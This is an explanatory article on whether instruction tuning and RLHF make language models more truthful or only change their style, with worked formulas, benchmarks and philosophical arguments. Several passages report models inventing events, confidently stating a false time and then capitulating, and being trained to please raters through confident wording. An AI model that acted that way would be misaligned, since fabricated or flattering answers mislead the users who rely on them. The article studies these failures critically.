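# Whether instruction tuning and RLHF make language models favour true statements or only change their style

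## How language models are trained after pretraining, and how factuality is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers build one in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to make these predictions from a huge collection of documents, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further, on example answers and on judgements of its own answers by people or other programs, until it behaves like an assistant. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all went through both phases. Researchers disagree about how post-training affects the truth of what a model writes.

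According to an explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, may continue the question "What is the capital of France?" with "(2 points)", as though it came from an exam paper. A version tuned to follow instructions answers "Paris". The tuned model is plainly more useful, but it is harder to say whether it is more truthful. The base model's continuation contains nothing false, and it does not show that the model lacks the fact, since a prompt laid out as a quiz with a few answers filled in will usually draw out the answer.

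On the style-only reading, post-training changes the tone and format of a model's output but not how likely it is to be true. On the output-bias reading, post-training makes true output more likely, but the model remains a token predictor. On the truth-aim reading, suitable post-training makes truth part of what the model's internal states are for.

### The training steps, and where truth can enter

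Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 receives as "met", "aph" and "ysics". In pretraining, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that actually came next more probable. To generate text, a program samples a token according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

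Pretraining favours true statements only so far as they make text easier to predict. They do to some extent, because accurate sources tend to agree with one another. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want a model to represent the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers. A perfect predictor of human text would assert it roughly that often.

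Instruction tuning, or supervised fine-tuning (SFT), still trains the model to predict the next token, but on different text. Developers collect instructions with good answers and train the model to predict those answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known published case, InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI tuned with about 40 contractors and, for this step, some 13,000 training prompts. This step trains the model on true statements if the people writing the answers have their facts right. However, the training loss has no separate term for truth. It penalises a wrong date, but also an equally good opening phrase that the contractor happened not to use. Newer pipelines often take the answers from other models, so the trained model learns those models' mistakes along with their facts. *Olmo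 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose instruction tuning used about 2.15 million prompts, with answers from GPT-4.1 replacing older ones from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The reward model gives every answer a score r, and the usual assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

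1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

so that a lead of two points means a preference about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices. A contractor who spots a false claim can rank it down, and one who misses it cannot. The signal is also noisy: Ouyang and colleagues report that their labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. They put helpfulness first when collecting the training data, and asked for truthfulness and harmlessness to come first only in the final evaluation.

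Labelers' preferences also don't always push models in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones and that reward models pick up this bias. OpenAI told its labelers to reward epistemic humility, and the InstructGPT team suspected that this made the model hedge too much. In an example the team chose to illustrate this, the models were asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. Base GPT-3 wrote that the pumpkin would pull the cannonball in because pumpkins are strong magnets. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, then listed some possibilities. A labeler comparing the two has to decide whether a false answer is worse than an evasive one.

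In the reinforcement learning step the model writes answers to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. A penalty keeps the model close to where it started. For each answer y to a prompt x, training maximises

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

where π is the probability the model now gives the answer, π_SFT is the probability the instruction-tuned model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. No person looks at the answers at this point. A false answer with a high score counts for as much as a true one.

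Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly. The result depends on where the pairs come from. Many of Olmo 3's pairs are labelled without judging either answer. The preferred answer comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller. The larger model presumably gets more facts right, so training on these pairs indirectly favours true statements, but it also favours other traits of the larger model's answers. Ettinger and colleagues found that the preferred answers were also longer, and they filtered the chat pairs to keep the difference within 100 tokens.

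Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a maths answer or runs the code, is the most direct way to train a model for correctness. Olmo 3's training ends with a stage of this type, mixed with general chat. Over that stage, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on a maths benchmark rose from 79.6 to 87.3, while its score on PopQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.7 to 14.1. The 32-billion-parameter version's scores moved in the same directions. Rewarding correct maths answers evidently need not improve recall of facts, although an accuracy score alone cannot show whether a model has lost facts or declines to answer more often.

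Base and tuned models are also harder to tell apart than they were in 2022. The Olmo 3 developers put instruction data and reasoning traces into the last part of base training, so some of what people credit to post-training may already be present in the "base" model. However, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes Olmo 3 versions in which reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model, without instruction tuning or DPO first, so researchers can study reinforcement learning separately from those methods.

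### What "the underlying mechanism" can mean

The claim that a tuned model is still a token predictor underneath can mean several things, some of them true and others false.

They are right if they mean the sampling loop, since a tuned model still computes probabilities, and a program still draws a token, appends it and repeats. But the loop is compatible with all three readings. As Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, any probability distribution over whole texts determines a distribution for the next word given the words so far, and human speakers also produce one word at a time.

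Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining objective, next-token prediction, but applies it to narrower text, as a CSET explainer points out. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise a score, and the explainer concludes that "predicting the most likely next word" no longer describes the resulting models accurately. InstructGPT's final objective combined the reward and the penalty with a third term for next-token prediction on ordinary pretraining text, which the team added because tuning had worsened results on some standard language tests.

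Like pretraining, post-training changes the weights, but it usually leaves the architecture unchanged. It can take far less computation than pretraining. Tuning the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for the supervised step and 60 for the reinforcement learning, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. Post-training can still have a large effect, since labelers preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the base GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

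*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared the internal representations of six base models with those of their tuned versions. These representations are the patterns of numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes a text, and the study examined them with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on those numbers. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", probes separated true from false almost perfectly in every model, base or tuned. Several base models still answered badly when asked whether the statements were true, and post-training corrected this. Much of the improvement came from a change in how existing information reached the answer, though in one of the four models that Laubrock traced, a change in the representation of the statement itself also contributed strongly. Changing how information reaches the answer can also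 make answers worse. When models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made their answers less sensitive to the truth on average.

### Accuracy, hallucination, abstention and calibration

Factuality is how far a model's statements agree with the world, and researchers measure it in several ways that can conflict. Factual accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement presented as fact, and the hallucination rate is the share of all questions that the model answers with one, although some researchers divide by only the questions the model attempted. The InstructGPT team used "hallucination" to mean information in a summary or similar answer that was missing from the supplied text. Abstention means declining to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language companion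 to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, argues that hallucinations are avoidable because a model can always say that it doesn't know.

Suppose two models face the same ten questions. Model A answers everything. Model B declines half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 5 | 4 |
| Wrong | 5 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Hallucination rate, all questions | 50% | 10% |
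| Right when it answers | 50% | 80% |

A test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise ranks A above B. Kalai and colleagues show that such grading favours a model that guesses over an otherwise identical one that abstains when unsure, and they blame it for much of the hallucination that remains after post-training. If the test deducts a quarter of a point for each wrong answer, A and B tie, and if it deducts more, B wins. If A and B were the same model before and after tuning, tuning would have cut its hallucination rate by four fifths without necessarily teaching it any facts. The model would also give one fewer correct answer, so someone looking only at accuracy would report that tuning did harm.

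Real models show the same reversal. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, found that GPT-4o answered 38.2% of their questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-4o has the higher accuracy, but if each error loses a point, it scores −22.6 per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2.

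A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that three quarters of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer tokens, or asking the same question many times and counting how often the most common answer recurs. They often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. Different ways of measuring confidence can give different results. When Wei and colleagues asked for percentages, the models consistently overstated their confidence, but when they asked each question 100 times, the frequency of the most common answer from OpenAI's o1-preview roughly matched its accuracy.

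A model's ordinary wording is a poorer guide to whether its answer is correct. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so a hedge is some indication of error, but hardly one a reader could rely on.

### The benchmarks

Four question sets recur in the research on tuning and truth.

- TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, many of them built to draw out popular misconceptions.
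- TriviaQA collects general-knowledge questions written by trivia enthusiasts.
- PopQA has about 14,000 questions generated from the Wikidata database, many about obscure people and works.
- SimpleQA, which Wei and colleagues introduced, has 4,326 short questions with a single indisputable answer, chosen because GPT models tended to get them wrong.

A benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring method. On TruthfulQA, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, had models pick the correct answer from four or five options, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had people rate free-written answers. In the free-written version, "I have no comment" counts as truthful, so raters also judge whether an answer is informative. Older benchmarks can also be too easy for newer models, as Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA to be for the leading models of 2024. They estimated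 that about 3% of the questions or reference answers in their own benchmark, SimpleQA, were faulty. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later cut it to 1,000 questions to remove wrong labels, duplicates and a skew towards certain topics.

The small Olmo 3 Instruct model answered 3.3% of a SimpleQA sample correctly from its weights alone and 79.2% with a search tool. The score without search is evidence of what the model learned in training, whereas adding search makes the test mostly a measure of how well it uses web pages.

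All four sets consist of short questions, but people often want long answers. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested 16 models on the same factual questions, asked once in isolation and once inside a larger request. The answers often didn't match. For example, a model could give Einstein's birth date correctly when asked for it, then get it wrong in an account of his life.

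## Philosophical arguments about truth as an aim, and the tests they suggest

If a model's SimpleQA score rises after post-training, one observer may say that the model now aims at the truth, another that the probabilities of its answers have shifted, and a third that it was indifferent to truth before and still is. All three can accept the score but disagree about what produced it, and therefore about how the model will answer untested questions.

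### A skewed distribution

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that when people give a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was", they are really asking which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of public text. The same goes for "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" and for "Twinkle twinkle". A reader takes the first completion as a fact about the world, the second as a fact about a novel and the third as a line from a nursery rhyme, but the model's task is the same each time. Shanahan concludes that a bare model has no notion of truth or falsehood.

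In his view, post-training changes this very little. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom some people adore and others loathe. A base model might be equally likely to continue "Boris Frump is a" with high praise or a crude insult. If raters are told to favour neutral answers, a model tuned on their ratings will write something like "a well-known politician". The tuned model now predicts which words are likely to come next among those that users and raters would approve of. It still describes the distribution of words in human language, "albeit one that has been slightly skewed".

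Shanahan supports this with two comparisons. First, ordinary pretraining would produce a similar model if developers added enough text written by the raters to the training data. Second, with an enormous number of raters and an extremely long time, feedback alone could turn a network that writes random tokens into something like a pretrained model. Raters would first reward the occasional meaningful phrase and eventually whole sentences. He concludes that the finished model matters more than the process that made it.

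None of this supports the view that training changes only style. Shanahan himself says feedback can improve factual accuracy and reduce fabrication. The Frump example is about tone, but raters can skew a distribution towards true statements in the same way. The word "slightly" is not based on a measurement.

Suppose a base model completes a sentence about a popular misconception truthfully half of the time, and after tuning it does so nine times in ten. The program that samples the tokens hasn't changed, just as a loaded die is rolled in the same way as a fair one. A system that only ever samples the next token can therefore have a real bias towards truth.

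Munn, Magee and Arora (2023), in *Truth machines*, recorded a shift of this kind. They ran 100 queries of "Two plus two equals" on GPT-3 and InstructGPT models of every available size, allowing one-word replies. The larger base models got the sum wrong more often, up to a quarter of the time. Their most common error was "five", the Party's answer in George Orwell's *1984*. Answers to "one plus one" and "three plus three" varied much less, so the models were probably repeating the novel rather than miscalculating. All but one of the tuned models did not make the mistake. ChatGPT never made it, but correctly answered "Five" when asked what the Party announces in the book.

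This result could mean that tuning taught the models to prefer true sums, or only that it taught them to treat a bare phrase as a question instead of the start of a quotation. The second explanation fits the style-only reading. A base model would presumably also write "four" if the prompt looked like a page of arithmetic.

### The charge of indifference

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, make the stronger claim that ChatGPT produces bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues call it hard bullshit if the speaker also means to mislead people about their aims, and soft bullshit otherwise. They are sure that ChatGPT produces the soft kind and think that it may produce the hard kind.

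They argue that if ChatGPT has no intentions, it has no intention to convey truths. If it does have intentions, these come from its design, and its developers designed it to produce convincing, human-like text. They accept that true sentences are often likely ones, so ChatGPT may well say true things more often than chance. But they reply that human bullshitters also say many true things, because truth helps them convince people, so ChatGPT's accuracy would not show that it isn't bullshitting.

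That last step makes the charge hard to test, since no benchmark score could count against it. The first case is also very easy to satisfy. A pocket calculator has no intention to convey truths, and few people would call its answers bullshit. Hicks and colleagues exclude rocks and books by arguing that ChatGPT, unlike them, appears to perform speech acts and has the function of convincing people. Their argument therefore depends mostly on the claim about ChatGPT's function.

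They explain how ChatGPT works by describing next-word prediction, and leave out the stage at which raters compare answers. Yet when they argue that ChatGPT may have something like intentions, they liken its development to artificial selection, which they say gives a system a direction much as intentions do. If that is right, developers who selected for true answers would give the model a function that includes truth.

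Fisher (2024) objects that indifference seems to be a state of mind, and that something without a mind can't be a speaker, just as wind that makes a "shhh" sound in the trees hasn't told anybody to be quiet. She proposes a notion of "mindless bullshitting" that requires no mental states: responding to a factual question with a statement that the system has not assessed for truth or falsity. This definition covers ordinary next-word generation, but not a system that compares its draft with online sources before showing it to the user, or one that passes a question about distances to the calculation engine Wolfram Alpha. Even a poor check is enough, so a system that makes errors because it checked bad sources isn't bullshitting. Fisher also allows for a system that checks every statement and releases only the false ones, which would be closer to a liar.

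In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond, though she knew of no such event. ChatGPT described a visit to the countryside in the summer of 1992, with laughing onlookers. In November it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of the incident. Fisher adds that other users still got invented stories, although this reply made it look as though ChatGPT had started to check its answers.

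Her definition depends on when answers are checked. Raters may check answers during RLHF, but they don't check the answers that users later receive. A tuned model could therefore be right far more often than its base model and still be bullshitting, unless some process inside the network checks each answer as the model writes it.

Some critics would rather judge the output. Wyatt, in *Output first*, slides for a talk, reports an objection by Gunkel and Coghlan (2025) that models tuned for correctness appear to track truth, so it is misleading to call them wholly indifferent to it. Wyatt then proposes that an assertion is bullshit if someone offers it as a contribution to an inquiry and it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. By this standard, a reading list of five invented articles is bullshit, but a critique by Claude that finds real flaws in a draft paper isn't. Hicks and colleagues would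 have to call both bullshit. Wyatt's definition is useful to users, who care about the answer they get. It doesn't help decide whether tuning has made truth an aim, because a model could produce useful answers either way.

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) blames RLHF itself for models' indifference to truth. He argues that because raters prefer confidence to admissions of ignorance, training produces models that please users instead of informing them. One model, asked for the time in Tokyo, replied that it was 3:47 PM. When the user objected that it had no access to live data, it apologised and agreed. DeVilling writes that "truth carries no gradient" in this training, meaning that a more truthful answer gets no extra reward.

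This claim is too strong. InstructGPT's labelers could rank down the falsehoods they noticed, so truth had some effect on the reward, though perhaps a weak one. DeVilling presents no new data on the size of this effect. The proposed remedy is to collect ratings that reward "I don't know" where evidence is lacking, which would work only if human feedback can carry information about truth. If it can, the fault would lie in raters' instructions and habits rather than in RLHF itself.

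DeVilling makes a better point about wording. A model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right is perfectly calibrated, but if it words every answer as "The answer is X", readers can't tell the 35 correct answers from the 15 wrong ones. Tuning might improve a model's internal estimate of what is true without improving what readers learn from it, or the reverse.

### Whether predicting tokens rules out tracking truth

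*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) argues that Shanahan infers too much from the training objective. Evolution favoured humans for leaving descendants rather than for having true beliefs, but people still track the truth about many things because it is useful. A network trained to predict text may likewise come to represent whether statements are true, if that improves its predictions.

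Shanahan makes a claim about mechanism as well as the objective. He writes that whatever mechanisms a model uses to predict words, they "cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of those words. Researchers can test this claim, and it is hard to reconcile with Laubrock's probes, which separated true from false negated statements almost perfectly even in base models. Shanahan could reply that real belief also requires the ability to revise a belief in the light of evidence from the world and to settle disagreements with other speakers. Even if he is right, a model doesn't need beliefs in this full sense for its output to favour true statements. Shanahan also concedes that talk of belief would perhaps be less problematic for a system that forms hypotheses about an image, verifies them, perhaps by asking a person, and then fine-tunes its language model not to make the statements that turned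 out false.

However, a successful probe does not by itself show that a model represents truth. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, and a model can meet each one to a varying degree.

- Accuracy: what a probe reads from the representation is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: the readings are consistent with one another. A model that represents "Paris is in France" as true should represent its negation as false, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
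- Uniformity: the same method of reading works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model draws on the representation when it works out what to write.

In earlier work they had shown why accuracy alone isn't enough. They re-examined probes from a study whose data included sentences like "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated ones. When they added negations to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. The probes had evidently learned something that correlated with truth in the original data. Researchers can't easily avoid this problem because they have to train probes on statements whose truth is settled, and for those statements "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online" and with "believed by most Westerners". Coherence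 doesn't rule out these alternatives either.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model meets all four standards. They cite some evidence against uniformity. The direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones can differ between plain and negated sentences about cities.

### Whether training can make truth an aim

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, grant for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs. They say beliefs have a distinctive standard of correctness. You make no mistake by imagining that you are head chef at a French restaurant when you aren't, but you do by believing it, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen.

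By that standard a base model has no beliefs. Training shapes its internal states to predict text, so a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse. The model may build an internal picture of the world because that helps it predict, and the picture may well be accurate. But if a simpler, false picture predicted the text better, it would not be defective.

RLHF can change the function of a model's internal states. Raters can reward answers for being truthful as well as for being helpful or concise, and training can then select internal states because they contribute to truthful answers. Truth becomes part of the standard of correctness for those states, and they can count as beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues mention other ways to give the states this function, such as connecting a model to a camera or pretraining it on text that developers chose because it was true. Text that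 merely happened to be true would not be enough, because whether the states count as beliefs depends on their function.

This is the truth-aim reading, and it conflicts with Shanahan's view that the finished model matters more than how it came about. If Hofweber and colleagues are right, two models with identical weights could differ in whether their states aim at truth, because developers selected one for truthfulness and got the other by luck. No experiment on the weights could tell these models apart. The truth-aim reading therefore makes predictions only if we also assume that the selection worked, meaning that tuning changed the network in ways that make it follow the truth more closely.

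That is doubtful for some models. InstructGPT's labelers put helpfulness first in the training data, and much of the improvement Laubrock found came from rerouting information the base models already had. A defender could reply that a state can acquire a new purpose when training puts it to a new use, as feathers did when birds began to fly.

Hofweber and colleagues raise a more serious doubt themselves. Raters reward what they believe to be true, so the model's states may be connected only to the raters' beliefs. They leave this open and note that a similar worry applies to human perception, which perhaps shows us only how the world appears. But people can correct their perceptions. If a stick looks bent in water, someone can reach in and feel that it is straight. A finished reward model will keep giving high scores to a misconception its raters shared, however often it comes up.

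Raters comparing two equally well-written answers, one true and one false, might pick the true one in 80 pairs out of 100 on subjects they know, but in only 30 out of 100 when they share a misconception. Training on these choices would push the model towards truth in the first area and away from it in the second. Ratings from the first area alone could not show whether the raters had rewarded truth or agreement with themselves, because the two nearly always coincide there. Probes trained on settled facts have the same problem. Munn and colleagues remark that a machine trained only on European texts from before 1500 would put the Earth at the centre of the universe. Raters from that period would have approved of this answer because they believed it too.

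Still, raters have general knowledge that helps them spot false answers. As Munn and colleagues point out, a labeler who knows little about antelopes knows that they are animals and have to eat and breathe, and can reject an answer that conflicts with this. Rewarding what raters believe comes close to rewarding truth when they know the subject or take the time to check, but otherwise it rewards plausibility. Automatic checks of maths and code don't depend on anyone's beliefs about the particular answer, but many questions can't be checked this way.

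A model can be biased towards truth without having truth as an aim. Shanahan compares a bare model to an encyclopaedia, which contains knowledge without knowing anything. If fact-checkers go through an encyclopaedia, the next edition will contain fewer false statements, but the book will still have no aims, and the entries the checkers skipped will be no better. If tuning has given a model something that works like an aim, the improvement should extend to questions unlike those the raters saw, and it should survive some pressure away from truth.

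### Five tests

The table lists what each reading predicts, with the truth-aim reading in the stronger form on which the selection for truth worked.

| Test | Style-only reading | Output-bias reading | Truth-aim reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do true answers gain more than equally polished false ones? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does the gain transfer to unlike questions? | Only tone and format transfer | Mostly to questions like those in training | Widely |
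| What happens when approval pulls away from truth? | Tone follows approval, content stays close to the base model's | Content follows approval | Content stays true, at some cost in approval |
| Does output depend on internal markers of truth? | No more than before tuning | Possibly, but it need not | Yes, across tasks and more than before tuning |
| Does a well-prompted base model do as well? | Yes | No | No, least of all on unfamiliar questions |

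To test selectivity, researchers can write pairs of answers that match in length, tone and confidence, one true (t) and one false (f), and compute the probability of each before and after tuning. The gain in favour of truth on a prompt x is

log [π(t|x) / π(f|x)] − log [π_base(t|x) / π_base(f|x)],

where π is the tuned model's probability and π_base the base model's. Say that both answers start at 1%. If both rise to 4%, the gain is zero, and tuning has favoured polish alone. If the true answer rises to 8% and the false one to 2%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4.

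For yes-or-no questions Hofweber and colleagues offer a similar measure. They define a model's credence in a statement p, meaning how strongly it believes p, as

a / (a + d),

where a is the total probability of all the ways of agreeing when asked whether p is the case, and d is the total for all the ways of disagreeing. Imagine a base model that gives "yes" 6% and "no" 2% and spends the rest on other text, such as further exam questions. Its tuned version gives "yes" 72% and "no" 24%. The tuned model says "yes" twelve times as often, but the credence is 0.75 in both. Here tuning has taught the model to answer the question and has not changed which answer it favours. Hofweber and colleagues warn that the measure fails for a model that has learned to lie.

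Tuning may look selective for truth when it only sharpens a model's probabilities, so that whichever answer was ahead gets further ahead. For example, squaring and rescaling a 60–40 split in favour of the truth gives about 69–31, which looks like a gain for truth, but the same operation turns a 40–60 split into about 31–69. The informative questions are therefore the ones on which the base model preferred the falsehood.

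To test transfer, a researcher might tune a model on geography and test it on medicine, then on negated sentences and long answers. The base model must already be able to produce the medical facts under some prompt, because aiming at truth cannot supply a fact that the network never learned. Abstaining more often is enough to lower the hallucination rate in every subject, so a model has learned something about truth only if it mainly declines questions that it would have got wrong.

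To test whether a model favours truth over approval, a user can press it for a false answer, or developers can train it further with raters who prefer false answers. Munn and colleagues tried the first on a small scale by telling GPT-4 to imagine that it was a Cartesian devil and prove that 2 + 2 = 5. GPT-4 replied that the answer is 4 in standard mathematics, then invented a separate operation, "devil's addition", that would give 5. The reply was truthful under pressure, but most raters would also like it, so it fits the output-bias reading equally well. A decisive test needs a falsehood that raters would reward. Further training is a harsher test, and researchers have measured a loss of truth-tracking after RLHF. Such a loss is evidence against a lasting aim, but it can't prove that the model never had one, since training that can create an aim can presumably remove one.

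The test of internal markers corresponds to the standard that Herrmann and Levinstein call "use". They describe a model choosing between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers could find the internal marker for "umbrellas help keep people dry", push it from true towards false and ask again. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on the marker. To learn anything about tuning, researchers would have to run the same test on the base model, which may already rely on the marker. Even strong reliance wouldn't show that a model aims to tell the truth because, as Herrmann and Levinstein say, a model that aims to deceive people would also do better with true beliefs.

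The result of comparing a tuned model with a well-prompted base model depends on who writes the prompt. Shanahan gives an example in which the text introduces a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" that correctly answers what 2 + 2 is and where Einstein was born, before the user's question appears. This prompt sets a format and also makes correct answers more likely. If the base model then matches the tuned one, tuning added no ability to give true answers that a good prompt couldn't bring out. Tuning may still have changed the answers people get when they type a question without such a prompt, which is how most people use these models. A fairer comparison would include a second prompt in the same format whose sample answers are fluent and wrong. If the base model is less accurate with the second prompt, the first did more than set the format. Base models like Olmo 3's have already seen instruction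 data, so comparing them with tuned models only compares less tuning with more.

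## What the mathematics of training predicts

RLHF moves a model towards answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty holds it near its starting point. If training finds the best compromise between the two, a short formula gives the new probability of every answer. We can use it to work out when tuning favours true answers and when it only makes the model answer more confidently.

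### How rewards change the probabilities

For a single prompt x, training maximises the average, over the model's own answers y, of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)],

which is the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving the model π away from the instruction-tuned π_SFT. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise this average. That requires the expression to have the same value for every answer. If one answer had a higher value than the rest, it would pay to make that answer more probable, which would increase the logarithm and bring the value down until it matched the others. Setting the expression equal to a constant and solving for π gives

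π(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a derivation of this kind. Rafailov and colleagues reach the same formula by rewriting the objective as a distance between the model and this distribution, which is smallest when the two are identical.

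The new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" with probability 0.55, "Sydney" with probability 0.40 and "I don't know" with probability 0.05, and that β is 0.5. A reward of 1 multiplies an answer's weight by e², or about 7.39, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. If only the true answer gets the reward, the weights are 4.06, 0.40 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 4.51, gives new probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The table also shows two other ways of assigning the same reward.

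| Answer | Before | Reward for truth | Reward for any confident answer | Reward for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.15 |
| Sydney | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| "I don't know" | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

When any confident answer earns the reward, "Canberra" and "Sydney" both become slightly more probable, and the increase comes entirely from "I don't know". The odds of the true answer against the false one stay at 1.375 to 1. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) states the general rule that answers with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had in the starting model. When only the true answer earns the reward, the odds rise to about 10 to 1.

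The formula also gives a value for the gain in favour of truth, the measure for comparing a true answer t with an equally polished false answer f. Relative to the instruction-tuned model, the gain is

(r(x, t) − r(x, f)) / β.

Anything that adds the same amount to the rewards for a true answer and a false one, such as a pleasant tone, cancels out. The same algorithm can change only style, if the reward model doesn't distinguish the two answers, or produce a bias towards truth, if the reward model scores the true answer higher.

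In the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. If 80 raters in 100 pick "Canberra" over "Sydney", the preference odds are 4 to 1, and training multiplies the model's odds by 4^(1/β). With β at 0.5, that factor is 16, which raises the odds on "Canberra" from 1.375 to 22. If only 30 in 100 pick "Canberra", because most of them share the misconception, the factor is about 0.18, and "Sydney" ends up four times as probable as "Canberra".

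A small β can turn a slight preference into a large change. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default in their DPO experiments. At that setting, if raters prefer the true answer only 55 times in 100, training would multiply its odds by more than seven. This is a further reason to doubt DeVilling's claim that truth carries no gradient in RLHF, since the reward for truth doesn't have to be strong. But training would amplify an equally slight preference for confident wording, or for a popular mistake, by the same factor.

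Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a rule for updating beliefs. The starting model supplies the prior probabilities, and e^(r/β) serves as the evidence. On this view, tuning revises an existing distribution instead of replacing it, much as Shanahan described. Whether the distribution ends up "slightly skewed" depends on the rewards and on β.

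They also show that without the penalty, the best policy gives the single highest-scoring answer every time, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that maximising expected reward itself creates this pressure towards a single answer, and that the penalty only opposes it. In the Canberra example, a reward for truth makes "Canberra" more than 99.99% probable even with the penalty, at β = 0.1.

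### What the formula leaves open

The derivation treats each prompt separately and assumes that the model can represent any distribution. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on some questions changes its answers to others in ways the formula does not predict.

Suppose developers ask for the capitals of Australia, Turkey and Canada, and reward "Canberra" over "Sydney", "Ankara" over "Istanbul" and "Ottawa" over "Toronto". A network could reach exactly the predicted probabilities by learning to favour either whatever it represents as true or the less famous city. Both networks would give the same answers to these three questions, but if asked for the capital of France, the first would favour "Paris" and the second might favour "Lyon". A few more training questions would expose the rule about famous cities, but they would do less to separate favouring the truth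 from favouring what raters believe. The output-bias and truth-aim readings differ mainly in what they predict for new questions, so the formula cannot show which is right.

The penalty for moving away from the starting model, weighted by β, limits what tuning can achieve with a given reward. Tuning multiplies the starting model's probabilities, so an answer that model would never give stays at zero. If the true answer starts at one in a million, a reward of 1 with β at 0.5 raises it to about seven in a million. With β at 0.1 it would in theory reach about 2%, but the reward model only scores answers that the model writes, and it would hardly ever write this one. RLHF is therefore much better suited to bringing out facts that the model already produces some of the time than to teaching it new ones.

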